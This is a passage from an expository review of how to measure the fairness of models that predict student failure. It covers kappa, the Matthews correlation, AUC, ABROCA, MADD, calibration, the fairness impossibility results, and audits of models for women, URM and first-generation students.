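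Both physics papers interpret kappa with a scale from a medical statistics textbook. On this scale, kappa is poor below 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, good up to 0.8 and excellent above that. The scale was meant for agreement between two observers, such as doctors reading the same scan, and its cut-offs have no particular basis in advising students. On another common scale, any kappa below 0.40 is poor, so the ratings of all four groups in the published table would drop to poor.

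### Why kappas are hard to compare between groups

Kappa also depends on how many students in the group fail. The next table holds the model's behaviour fixed at the overall rates from the physics data, a recall of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and changes only the failure rate. (The last column, the Matthews correlation, is another single-number score, discussed below.)

| Failure rate | Accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
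|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 12% | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The chance that a failing student is flagged is the same in every row, and so is the chance that a passing student is flagged. Yet kappa rises from "poor" through "fair" to "moderate" and then drops again. The top row shows what statisticians call the kappa paradox, in which accuracy is very high but kappa is very low. When hardly anyone fails, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100%, so even a few errors remove most of the possible improvement over chance.

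Kappa also depends on how many students the model flags. Yang and colleagues' forest has a kappa of 0.21 at the default threshold and 0.36 at the tuned one. Only the threshold changed, so the model was no better at distinguishing between students.

These two effects make the lower kappa for URM students (0.32, against 0.38 for women) hard to interpret. Recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 34 points for women and 35 points for URM students, so by that measure the model separates failing from passing students about equally well in both groups. But it flags URM students more readily. If the model had the same recall (38%) and false-alarm rate (4%) for URM students as for women, their kappa would be 0.41, higher than the women's, because more URM students fail. A lower kappa in one group is a reason to check the confusion matrix, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is worse for that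 group.

Equal kappas can be just as misleading, because a difference in recall can offset a difference in specificity. DeVore and colleagues' model for a C, D or F has a kappa of 0.49 for women and 0.48 for all students, but its recall is 0.61 for women and 0.69 overall, and its specificity is 0.87 for women and 0.80 overall. The model misses a larger share of the women who need help than of all students who do, and raises fewer false alarms about the other women. An adviser running a tutoring programme would care much more about the missed students than about the false alarms.

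### The Matthews correlation as an alternative

Some statisticians prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for the model's flags and one for the actual outcomes:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The argument for the Matthews correlation is that it needs no assumption about chance agreement, and that it is close to 1 only if recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. It also penalizes a model that flags few students less than kappa does. The forest at its default threshold has a Matthews correlation of 0.26, computed from reconstructed counts, compared with a kappa of 0.21.

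The Matthews correlation shares kappa's main weakness. In the table of failure rates, it also moves from 0.19 to 0.43 while the model's error rates stay the same. Its formula divides zero by zero for the always-pass rule, so software has to fill in a value by convention. It means even less to an adviser than kappa does. When a model flags about as many students as fail, the two scores are nearly equal. In the physics data, the Matthews correlation is 0.38 for women and 0.33 for URM students, so switching to it would change nothing.

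DeVore and colleagues compared most of the other scores and reached a similar view of single-number scores. They found that kappa distinguished models better than AUC did, but objected that it has no intuitive link to the confusion matrix, so it is not clear how improving it changes the predictions. F1 came closest to their aim of balancing recall and precision. They recommend starting with recall, specificity and precision together.

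### A problem with the published AUCs

AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so changing the threshold should not affect it. But in Yang and colleagues' results, AUC rises from 0.57 to 0.68 when only the threshold changes.

The researchers probably calculated AUC from the yes-or-no flags instead of the risk scores. Such flags give a ROC curve with just one point, joined to the corners by straight lines, and the area under it is (recall + specificity)/2, which is balanced accuracy. For women, that is (0.38 + 0.96)/2 = 0.67, which matches the published AUC. Every other row of results in both papers also matches to within rounding.

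Both papers say that their overall models for the 7,184 students fall short of 0.80, a conventional standard for excellent discrimination, but that standard applies to an AUC calculated from scores. The real AUCs are probably higher, because a full curve normally bows above the straight lines. The nearly equal figures for women and URM students (both 0.67) mean only that recall and specificity add up to about the same total in each group, which was already clear from the confusion matrices. The model may still rank students better in one group than in the other.

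### Measuring the difference between two groups

The simplest measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups on one of these scores. Fairness researchers have given several of these differences names of their own. For women and men in the reconstructed data, they look like this:

| Name in the fairness literature | What it compares | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical (or demographic) parity | Share flagged | 7% | 12% |
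| Equal opportunity | Recall | 38% | 44% |
| Predictive equality | False-alarm rate | 4% | 8% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 49% | 43% |
| Treatment equality | Missed students per false alarm | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Equalized odds adds the gap in recall to the gap in false-alarm rates, for a total of about 0.09 here. Treatment equality is hard to use with small groups because it has no upper limit and cannot be computed if a group has no false alarms. The names of the measures can also mislead readers, since Le Quy and colleagues treat passing as the positive outcome, so "equal opportunity" in their results compares students who pass, not students who fail.

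All of these depend on the threshold. ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, avoids this by comparing the groups at every false-alarm rate *t* from 0 to 1:

ABROCA = ∫ | ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t) | dt.

The absolute value matters if the curves cross. A model might rank women better than men near the top of the list and worse further down. The two AUCs could then be equal, but ABROCA would still be above zero. ABROCA can't be smaller than the difference in AUC. Its values are hard to judge by eye, partly because they follow no standard statistical distribution, as Borchers found. Even the best-fitting candidate failed in the tails.

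ABROCA can miss unequal error rates at the threshold used to flag at-risk students, because each group's ROC curve depends only on how the model ranks students within that group. If the model added 0.2 to every URM student's risk score, their curve and ABROCA would stay the same, although many more of them would cross the threshold. The physics results may be a mild case of this. The points for women (4% false alarms, 38% recall) and URM students (13% and 48%) could well lie on a single curve. ABROCA would then be near zero, even though passing URM students got false alarms about three times as often as passing women.

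Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed a measure that does detect such a shift. MADD (Model Absolute Density Distance) compares the distribution of scores in the two groups and ignores who actually passed. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins, finds the share of each group in each bin, and adds up the absolute differences:

MADD = Σ | share of group 1 in bin k − share of group 2 in bin k |.

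MADD runs from 0, when the two groups' score distributions are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. If 60%, 30% and 10% of one group have low, medium and high scores, and the other group's shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, MADD is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. For the distributions to match, 20% of one group, half the MADD, would have to change bins.

Verger and colleagues tested MADD on online courses at the Open University in the UK. In one social science course, they compared students from more and less deprived areas. A logistic regression had an ABROCA of only 0.03, but its MADD was 1.85, so the two groups' scores barely overlapped. A decision tree had the same ABROCA but a MADD of 0.85. An evaluator using ABROCA alone would have considered the two models equally fair.

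A high MADD may not be a fault. A perfect model, which gave every failing student a score of 1 and every passing student a score of 0, would have a MADD of twice the difference in failure rates between groups, or 0.09 for URM students and everyone else in the physics data. In a follow-up article, *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, Verger, Fan and colleagues defend leaving out the outcomes because past grades may themselves reflect historical bias. That is a good reason if the grades are suspect. But if they are a fair record of who needed help, forcing MADD towards zero would mean withholding flags from a group that needs more of them, or flagging students who don't need help.

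A low MADD does not prove that a model predicts well either. In the same course, a naive Bayes model had the lowest MADD for gender (0.52), but the researchers report that this type of model was right only 62% of the time, below their 70% baseline. They recommend using MADD only for models that already predict well.

Bin width needs care when groups are small. The original paper used steps of 0.01 and found that steps of up to 0.1 made no difference, but the follow-up treats the width as a setting to tune and gives an algorithm for choosing it. If scores were spread evenly over 100 bins, each bin would hold about two of the 194 URM students, and chance alone would produce a MADD above 0.5 even if the model scored both groups alike. With ten bins, chance would still contribute nearly 0.2.

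### When there are more than two outcomes

All these scores are calculated by treating each student's outcome as either a pass or a fail. Real outcomes have more categories, so someone has to choose the cutoff between passing and failing. Le Quy and colleagues moved the pass mark in a Portuguese school dataset from 4 to 16 points out of 20 and retested a decision tree. Every fairness measure changed, but not all in the same direction.

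Grazioso and colleagues examined what is lost when researchers merge outcomes. They used public records of college students who had dropped out (32%), were still enrolled (18%) or had graduated (50%). Choi and colleagues appear to have used the same records without the students still enrolled. Grazioso and colleagues trained random forests to predict all three outcomes and to distinguish each outcome from the other two, then compared the gaps between women and men.

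The gap in precision between women and men was 0.05 when dropout was compared with the other two outcomes merged, but 0.14 when all three were kept separate. An evaluator who saw only the two-way result would have thought the model's predictions about equally reliable for women and men. The gap in error rates also grew, from 0.09 to 0.15. Merging can hide this kind of gap because it treats a future dropout who is predicted to graduate the same as one who is predicted to be still enrolled, though a college might check on the second student and not the first.

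Part of the increase is built into the method, however. The three-way measure takes the largest gap over all the outcomes, so for precision it cannot be smaller than the gap for dropout alone. Much of the 0.14 comes from predictions that a student will still be enrolled, so it does not measure the gap in precision for dropout predictions. The gap for enrolled students was about 0.11 when the researchers looked at that outcome separately. Taking the largest of several noisy gaps also inflates the result by chance. The study's largest understatements, of up to 0.4, are for combinations of gender and international status, and only about 30 students (0.68%) were international men. Merging outcomes also occasionally exaggerated a gap. For gender, the gap in accuracy was 0.06 with dropout against the rest and 0.05 with three outcomes.

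The two-way measure is still relevant for a college that only wants to find likely dropouts. If advisers treat "still enrolled" differently from "on course to graduate", the evaluator should keep the categories separate and publish the gap for each, not just the largest gap.

### A minimum set of scores

A fairness evaluation should give the four confusion-matrix counts for each group and for the students outside it, along with recall, the false-alarm rate and precision, each with its margin of error. Recall shows whether the model misses one group's failing students more often. The false-alarm rate shows whether it wrongly flags one group's passing students more often, bothering or labeling them needlessly. Precision shows how far an adviser can trust that a flagged student will fail. Reporting all three makes it hard for a model that flags everybody or nobody to look good.

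The evaluation should also state which outcome counts as positive, what threshold the model used, what share of each group failed, and what share the model flagged. If it reports accuracy, it should also give the accuracy of predicting that every student passes. It should include an AUC calculated from the risk scores if the college may later change the threshold. Advisers who will see the scores also need to know whether a given score means the same risk in every group (calibration). Kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation are optional because readers can calculate them from the counts, whereas a reader given only a kappa of 0.38 cannot tell that the model missed 37 of 60 failing women.

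## Separating differences in failure rates from faults in the model

A gap in error rates between two groups can come from a fault in the model, such as underestimating the risk of one group's students. It can also arise when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly but the groups fail at different rates. The scores in a confusion matrix don't distinguish between these causes. To separate them, an evaluator needs to know which kinds of equality between groups to expect from a sound model.

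### Five definitions of a fair prediction

Most of the gaps named in the previous section become fairness criteria when they are required to be zero. Demographic parity requires the same share of students to be flagged in every group, equal opportunity requires the same recall, equalized odds requires the same recall and false-alarm rate, and predictive parity requires the same precision. Calibration applies to the risk scores themselves and requires students with the same score to fail equally often, whatever their group.

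Demographic parity does not depend on which students fail. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it suitable for hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting a risk that differs between groups.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare the model's predictions across groups for students who had the same outcome, while predictive parity and calibration compare outcomes across groups for students who received the same prediction. An adviser looking at a list of names has only the predictions, since nobody yet knows who will fail, so the second pair of measures fits the adviser's situation. A student who passed after being wrongly predicted to fail is more likely to care about the first pair.

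Calibration is stricter than predictive parity in one way, because it must hold at every score and not just on average across all flagged students. But it does not guarantee predictive parity. If one group's flagged students mostly score just above the threshold and the other's score far above it, precision will differ between the groups even though a given score corresponds to the same risk in both.

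### How the failure rate links the error rates

Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate are not independent of each other. Take a group of N students, of whom a share p fails:

1. The number of failing students is pN, and the model flags recall × pN of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false alarms. At a precision of two-thirds, that is half a false alarm per correct flag.
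3. The number of false alarms is therefore recall × pN × (1 − precision)/precision.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N students who pass gives the false-alarm rate.

The result is

false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier and any group. The scores of DeVore and colleagues' model for predicting "failure", which here means a grade of C, D or F, follow it closely.

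| Group | Failure rate | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate from the formula | Published false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33% | 69% | 61% | 13% | 13% |
| All students | 37% | 67% | 69% | 20% | 20% |
| First-generation students | 39% | 65% | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| URM students | 47% | 67% | 78% | 34% | 34% |
| Students not ready for calculus | 57% | 70% | 82% | 46% | 45% |

The agreement is also a check on the figures. The paper's abstract gives a recall of 67% for URM students, but putting that recall into the formula would produce a false-alarm rate of 29%, which does not match the published table.

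If a researcher gave women and URM students the same precision (67%) and recall (69%), the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 16% for women and 30% for URM students, because p/(1 − p) is 0.48 for women and 0.87 for URM students. If she instead equalized recall at 69% and the false-alarm rate at 20%, precision would be 63% for women and 75% for URM students. She cannot equalize all three while the failure rates differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or catches no failing students.

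Chouldechova published this result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The company replied that Black and White defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data they used, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

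Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated at every value in each group, so that, for example, 30% of students with a score of 0.3 fail. The average score of students who fail must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of students who pass.

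A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let s₁ be the average score of a group's failing students and s₀ that of its passing students. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its failure rate:

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = s₀ / (1 − s₁).

If both groups have the same s₀ and s₁, the right-hand side is the same for both, and so is the failure rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₀ is 0, s₁ is 1 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal failure rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, even if an adviser estimates each student's risk by hand.

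Calibrated scores can sometimes give both groups equal error rates at a single shared threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derived the conditions under which this is possible and constructed such scores for COMPAS. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because precision must then differ between the groups, by the formula above, and the average scores of failing or passing students will still differ too. The method looks for the most accurate score that is calibrated and gives equal error rates, which may be less accurate than the best score available without those requirements.

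### Why one threshold produces unequal errors

The theorems show that some gap must exist, but which group has the higher recall depends on how risk is distributed in each group. The following invented example has two groups of 1,000 students and three possible risk scores. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 20% of students with a score of 0.2 fail in both groups, and the same holds for the other two scores.

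| Risk score | Group A: students | Group A: fail | Group B: students | Group B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 650 | 130 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 300 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 335 | 1,000 | 470 |

The college flags every student with a score above 0.45. This catches 205 of the 335 failing students in group A, a recall of 61%, and 390 of 470 in group B, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is 22% in group A and 40% in group B, and precision is 59% and 65%. All three measures differ even though the model estimates every student's risk correctly and the college treats students with the same risk identically. Recall and the false-alarm rate are higher in group B because a larger share of both its failing and its passing students have a risk above 0.45.

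Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe it in lending in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the bank may have held them to a higher standard, or the two groups may have faced the same standard but had different distributions of risk. We can tell whether the standard was the same only by comparing applicants who just qualified or just missed, because an average over all borrowers includes many who were not close to the cutoff.

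Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply this argument to risk scores in general and defend a single threshold. The same reasoning applies to tutoring. Suppose a place costs c and is worth b to a student who would otherwise fail, and nothing to one who would pass anyway. Offering it is worthwhile if risk × b is greater than c, so the best threshold is c/b. If help is worth three times what it costs, the college should flag students whose risk is above one-third. This threshold is the same for every group, provided costs and benefits are the same for everyone. Moving it for one group to equalize an error rate means helping some students whose risk is too low to justify the cost, or refusing some whose risk is high enough.

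They also reject the common view that a higher false-alarm rate means the model has poorer information about a group. In the Florida data, a model they fitted to predict violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, but it produced far more false alarms for Black defendants. When they made the scores of Black defendants less precise by merging high-risk with low-risk people, that group's false-alarm rate fell. It reached the White rate only when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A college could make its model look fairer in the same way, by making its predictions worse.

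Calibrated scores can also be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. An extreme version for the physics course would give each URM student that group's average score of 0.47 and each woman who is not URM her group's average of about a third. Those scores would be calibrated between the two groups, but at a threshold of 0.45 the college would flag all of the URM students and none of the other women. A fairness test therefore needs to check calibration alongside a measure of how well the model ranks students within each group, such as AUC.

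### What the physics gaps probably mean

The recall gaps in the physics table are mostly in the direction that differences in failure rates would produce. Women have the lowest failure rate and the lowest recall, while URM students and students not ready for calculus have higher failure rates and higher recall. First-generation students depart slightly from this pattern, but by less than their margin of error.

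A rough calculation indicates how much of the gap failure rates could explain. Assume that the model separates failing from passing students equally well in every group, that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale, and that the college flags students above the same true risk. Fitting the curves to the recall and false-alarm rate for all students, then changing only the failure rate, gives these results:

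| Group | Expected recall | Published recall | Expected false-alarm rate | Published false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 63% | 61% | 16% | 13% |
| First-generation students | 71% | 67% | 22% | 23% |
| URM students | 78% | 78% | 29% | 34% |
| Students not ready for calculus | 86% | 82% | 40% | 45% |

The same method gives men an expected recall of 70%, which matches the model's actual recall. Different failure rates would therefore produce about 7 points of the 9-point gap observed between men and women. Between URM students and everyone else, the expected and observed gaps are both about 10 points. The assumptions are simple and the groups are small, so this only suggests that differences in failure rates could account for most of the observed gaps.

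DeVore and colleagues write that the difference in accuracy must come from some feature of men or women missing from the university's records, and they suggest collecting homework scores or measures of students' attitudes. Such data might well raise recall in every group. But the gaps between groups could remain, because the groups would still fail at different rates, and only near-perfect prediction would remove the effect of that difference.

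The calculation does not rule out a smaller fault in the model. With calibrated scores, a group with a lower failure rate would usually have lower precision too. The calculation gives a precision of 66% for women and 70% for URM students, but the published figures are 69% and 67%. The model may slightly underestimate women's risk and overestimate that of URM students. The differences could also be chance, since the margins of error are about 7 points for women and 9 for URM students. The published tables do not include the failure rate at each score in each group, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

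*Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in a model built to be calibrated. It used records of 667 computer engineering students at a European university, 43% of whom had left by the second year. Dropout was 58% among foreign students and 41% among nationals, and 49% among students with lower admission grades compared with 37% among the rest. In both comparisons, the group that dropped out more often had higher average risk scores, both among students who stayed (more false alarms) and among students who left (fewer missed dropouts). The study measured these errors by average score instead of by a threshold. The test data included only 258 students, perhaps 30 of them foreign, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

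### The errors still fall on students

A gap in error rates can harm students even if the model estimates their risk correctly. If a college used the physics model to keep students out of a demanding programme, it would refuse about 34% of the URM students who would have got an A or B, compared with about 20% of the other students who would have got those grades.

Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty to a criminal sentence, the expected difference in punishment between Black and White defendants who would not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false-alarm rates. This holds whether the gap comes from a faulty model or from different rates of reoffending. She limits the argument to ratings that bring a penalty and notes that some are used to offer help instead. Kleinberg and colleagues also take the complaint seriously, since passing students in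 the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, focus on such errors. The algorithms they discuss wrongly predict failure more often for Black and Hispanic students, including many who go on to graduate. A philosophical article, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), accepts that false-alarm rates can matter indirectly but denies that equal rates are a measure of fairness. Equalizing them requires setting a different threshold for each group without regard to what serves its members. Miscalibration, by contrast, leads to treating people differently without justification.

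Both sides have a point. If a flag excludes students, a sound model may still be the wrong tool because its uncertainty leads to too many capable students in one group being excluded. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves allow exceptions to the single threshold. A mistake may harm one group more than another, and a diverse student body may benefit everybody, which could justify different standards for admission. They want a college to defend those standards by weighing harms and benefits, not by showing that they equalize an error rate.

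For a tutoring programme, equalizing the false-alarm rate can harm the group it is meant to protect. In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec (2020) trained a random forest on records from a US research university to predict who would get at least the median grade in six required courses. Their "positive" prediction is success, so the figures below are converted to describe predictions of failure, where "failing" means getting less than the median grade.

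| | URM, one threshold | Others, one threshold | URM, separate thresholds | Others, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score above which the model flags a student | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Share flagged | 53% | 25% | 44% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 15% | 24% | 24% |
| Recall | 75% | 47% | 71% | 65% |
| Precision | 63% | 58% | 70% | 54% |

Recall and precision in this table are calculated from the published rates. With separate thresholds, the false-alarm rates are equal and the gap in recall is much smaller, but the gap in precision grows from about 5 points to 16. The researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, so the false-alarm rates would probably match less closely for new students. A URM student with a score of 0.50 is now not flagged, while a White or Asian student with a score of 0.45 is. If a flag brings tutoring and the scores mean about the same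 in both groups, the correction moves help away from URM students at higher risk. If a flag keeps students out of a course, the correction removes a barrier for some URM students. Lee and Kizilcec conclude that using separate thresholds "may be considered unfair" in itself, since it holds some students to a stricter standard because of their group.

### Error rates and calibration disagree in Virginia

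Virginia's community colleges provide the clearest evidence that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) built two models from the college system's records and compared Black and White students. They had hundreds of thousands of test records, so chance variation was a much smaller problem for them than for the physics researchers.

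| | Course model | Degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | D, F or withdrawal | No degree or certificate within six years |
| Training data | 4,414,694 course enrolments, 2014–2018 | 323,182 students |
| Test data | 754,209 course enrolments, 2019 | 62,618 students |
| Variables | 287 | 294 |
| Failure rate, Black students | 31% | 78% |
| Failure rate, White students | 20% | 61% |

Both models are logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of variables into a probability. The basic versions don't use race. For the degree model, the researchers had six years of data on each student, but they cut the records short at random to resemble those of current students, many of whom have been enrolled for only a term or two. They flagged a student if the predicted chance of success was below the average success rate in the training data.

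Both models appear to overestimate Black students' risk when judged by their error rates. The course model flagged 60% of the Black students who failed and 52% of the White students who failed. The formula, applied to these figures and the precision, gives a false-alarm rate of about 21% for Black students and 14% for White students. The degree model's false-alarm rates are about 36% for Black students and 20% for White students. Bird and colleagues note that several earlier studies concluded from similar comparisons that algorithms overestimate Black students' risk.

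The calibration results for the course model, by contrast, show that it was too optimistic about Black students relative to White students with similar scores. Within nearly every narrow band of scores, White students succeeded more often than Black students. Among students in the lowest 30% of scores, 47.2% of Black students and 53.8% of White students completed the course. If a college offered tutoring only to students below a cut-off, some Black students just above it would miss out even though they were at higher risk than some White students below it.

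These findings are compatible because error rates depend on both the failure rate and any fault in the scores. Black students failed at a higher rate, so the model flagged more of them and raised more false alarms about them. Its scores also understated their risk, which reduced the number it flagged, but the higher failure rate had a larger effect and hid this fault.

Bird and colleagues measured the size of the fault with a simulation:

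1. Select all Black and White students whose scores are below a chosen cut-off, such as the lowest 10%.
2. Compare how many of the selected students in each group actually succeeded.
3. If the Black students succeeded less often, add the unselected Black student with the lowest predicted chance of success and drop the selected White student with the highest.
4. Repeat until the two selected groups have the same success rate.

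For the course model and the lowest 10% of scores, the procedure increased the number of Black students selected by 23.3% and reduced the number of White students selected by 14%. The percentage of all Black students who were selected rose from 14.1% to 17.3%. The increase was similar at every cut-off the researchers tried, up to the lowest 70%. A college can't use the procedure to choose students because it requires knowing in advance who will succeed.

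The simulation probably overstates the fault because it compares averages over everyone below the cut-off, so it is also subject to infra-marginality. In the invented example above, 41% of group A's flagged students passed and 35% of group B's did, so the simulation would have moved places from group A to group B even though the scores were perfectly calibrated. A stricter version would stop when the last White student selected and the next Black student in line had the same actual risk. Infra-marginality affects the results in narrow bands much less, so the direction of the finding is sound for the course model even if 23.3% is too high.

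The degree model is a weaker case. Its scores looked fairly well calibrated in the lower and middle ranges. Among students in the lowest 30%, 3.4% of Black and 4.1% of White students finished a degree. That difference is less than one point, though chance alone would seldom produce it in a sample this large. Because so few of these students finish, the simulation has to move many of them to close a very small gap. It raised the number of Black students selected by more than 20% when the cut-off was the lowest 20%, but by only 4.4% when the cut-off was the lowest half.

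Among students with high scores, the degree model was clearly miscalibrated in the same direction, so Black students finished less often than White students with the same scores. If a college used those scores to award places in an honours programme, the fault would benefit Black students. AUC was slightly lower for Black students in both models (0.777 against 0.801 for courses, and 0.880 against 0.893 for degrees), so the models ranked them slightly less accurately. Bird and colleagues found little sign that under-representation in the training data caused the miscalibration, and better evidence that Black students' shorter college records contributed to it.

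### Choosing a measure to fit the use

| What the college does with the prediction | Most serious error | What to compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a limited number of tutoring places to students with the highest risk | Passing over a student at higher risk than those who get a place | Calibration near the threshold |
| Contacts every student who may be in trouble, at little cost | Missing a failing student | Recall |
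| Keeps flagged students out of a course or steers them to another major | Excluding a student who would have passed | False-alarm rate, then calibration |
| Shows advisers the flag or score and leaves the decision to them | Misjudging what the flag or score means for a student | Precision for flags, calibration for scores |

Demographic parity fits none of these uses well when failure rates differ. It would require flagging URM students in the physics course no more often than women, although URM students got a C, D or F far more often.

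The evaluator should interpret any gap in recall or false alarms alongside the groups' failure rates. If the group with the higher failure rate has both higher recall and more false alarms, the difference in failure rates may be the whole explanation. A group with a higher failure rate but lower recall than other students needs investigation, because with one threshold and equally good predictions, that group should have higher recall.

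To check calibration, the evaluator can sort the test students into bands by risk score and compare the groups' failure rates within each band, looking most closely at the bands on either side of the threshold. A small group may have only a few students in each band. Wider bands hold more students, but they mix students with different risks, which brings back the problem of comparing averages. The evaluator can instead fit a logistic regression that predicts failure from both risk score and group membership. If membership still predicts failure after accounting for the score, the same score corresponds to a different risk of failure in each group. The regression uses every student in the test data, but it can miss a fault that affects only part of the score range, as in the Virginia degree model.

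## What audits have found for women, minority and first-generation students

The research is often summarized as showing that student-outcome classifiers are "less accurate" for minority students, a phrase that Gándara and colleagues use in their abstract. "Less accurate" could mean that a model ranks these students less well, more often wrongly predicts that they will fail, or misses more of those who do fail. A model can have one of these problems while doing better than average on another.

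Most audits treat success as the positive outcome, but all the rates below treat failure as positive.

### Black and Hispanic students

Gándara and colleagues used a national survey that followed students who were in 10th grade in 2002. Among those who attended a four-year college, they predicted who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. The 27 predictors covered test scores, family background and type of high school. According to Gándara and Anahideh, they also covered first-year college grades and credits. The dataset has 15,244 students, but the main results exclude those with missing data. The data are old, since most of these students started college around 2004.

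The table compares the results of their random forest with those of Lee and Kizilcec's model of course grades, where a grade below the median counts as failing. The recall figures, and the accuracy figures for the national data, are calculated from the published rates.

| Data and group | Failure rate | False-alarm rate | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of predicting success for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
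| National, Black | 44% | 19% | 67% | 75% | 56% |
| National, Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 72% | 76% | 63% |
| National, White | 28% | 12% | 35% | 73% | 72% |
| National, Asian | 27% | 6% | 27% | 76% | 73% |
| Course grades, URM | 44% | 35% | 75% | 70% | 56% |
| Course grades, White and Asian | 30% | 15% | 47% | 74% | 70% |

In both datasets, the model wrongly predicted failure more often for minority students, but it also identified a far larger share of the minority students who did fail. In the national data, it missed about two-thirds of the White students who did not finish and only a third of the Black students. Overall accuracy was about the same for all four groups, though slightly lower for White students. The model was therefore "less accurate" for minority students among those who graduated, but not overall.

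The national model was only about one percentage point more accurate for White students than a rule predicting that everyone graduates, but 19 points more accurate for Black students. This is partly because the rule does badly for a group in which many students don't graduate. The model also distinguished graduates from non-graduates better among Black students, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.74, compared with 0.62 among White students.

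Differences in failure rates explain the direction of both gaps. If the model had separated Black graduates from non-graduates only as well as it did White ones, the higher failure rate alone would have given Black students a recall of about 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 39%, under the bell-curve assumptions of the previous section. The actual false-alarm rate was half that. The false alarms would still do harm if a college used the model to restrict admission.

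The model flagged about 40% of Black students and about 40% of Hispanic students as likely to fail, although Hispanic students failed less often. Among those flagged, about 74% of Black students and about two-thirds of Hispanic students did fail. The model may have overestimated the risk for Hispanic students relative to Black students, but none of the study's four fairness measures tests calibration, and the results for both groups varied a good deal between random splits of the data.

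An earlier audit found smaller gaps. Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker (2019), in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, studied 14,706 full-time students who entered a large public university in the southern US between 2006 and 2012. They trained five kinds of model to predict who would graduate within six years, using data from each student's first three terms and leaving out race and gender. They then compared each group with everyone else in the test data. Only 46% of the students graduated.

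The one consistent result concerned White students. All five models missed more White students who failed to graduate, by 3 to 4 percentage points, and raised 2 to 3.5 points fewer false alarms about White students. Hispanic students got 2 to 3 points more false alarms from the two tree-based models, but the other three models showed no significant gap. For Black students, no gap in either error was significant. (These differences appear to be shares of all students in a group. If so, the gap in recall between White students and the rest is nearly twice as large as the figures suggest.)

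The models flagged a smaller share of White students than of other students, even though White students failed to graduate slightly more often (about 55%, compared with 53%). A difference in failure rates therefore cannot explain the gap. Their predictions were too optimistic for White students relative to the others, which Anderson and colleagues consider the more serious error because a missed student may get no help from an adviser.

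Their AUCs don't support the common summary either. With the three linear models, AUC was 0.83 for Black students, 0.81 to 0.82 for Hispanic students and about 0.80 for White students. Among the large groups, AUC was lowest for Asian students, at between 0.74 and 0.77. Asian students also had the highest graduation rate of these groups, and many studies would have counted them among the majority.

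Gándara and colleagues reviewed other studies from before 2025 and report that most also found more false alarms for minority students, while results on other measures were mixed. One of the studies they cite compared several data sources and found more false alarms for Black, Hispanic or international students with every source except records of clicks on the course website.

### Women and men

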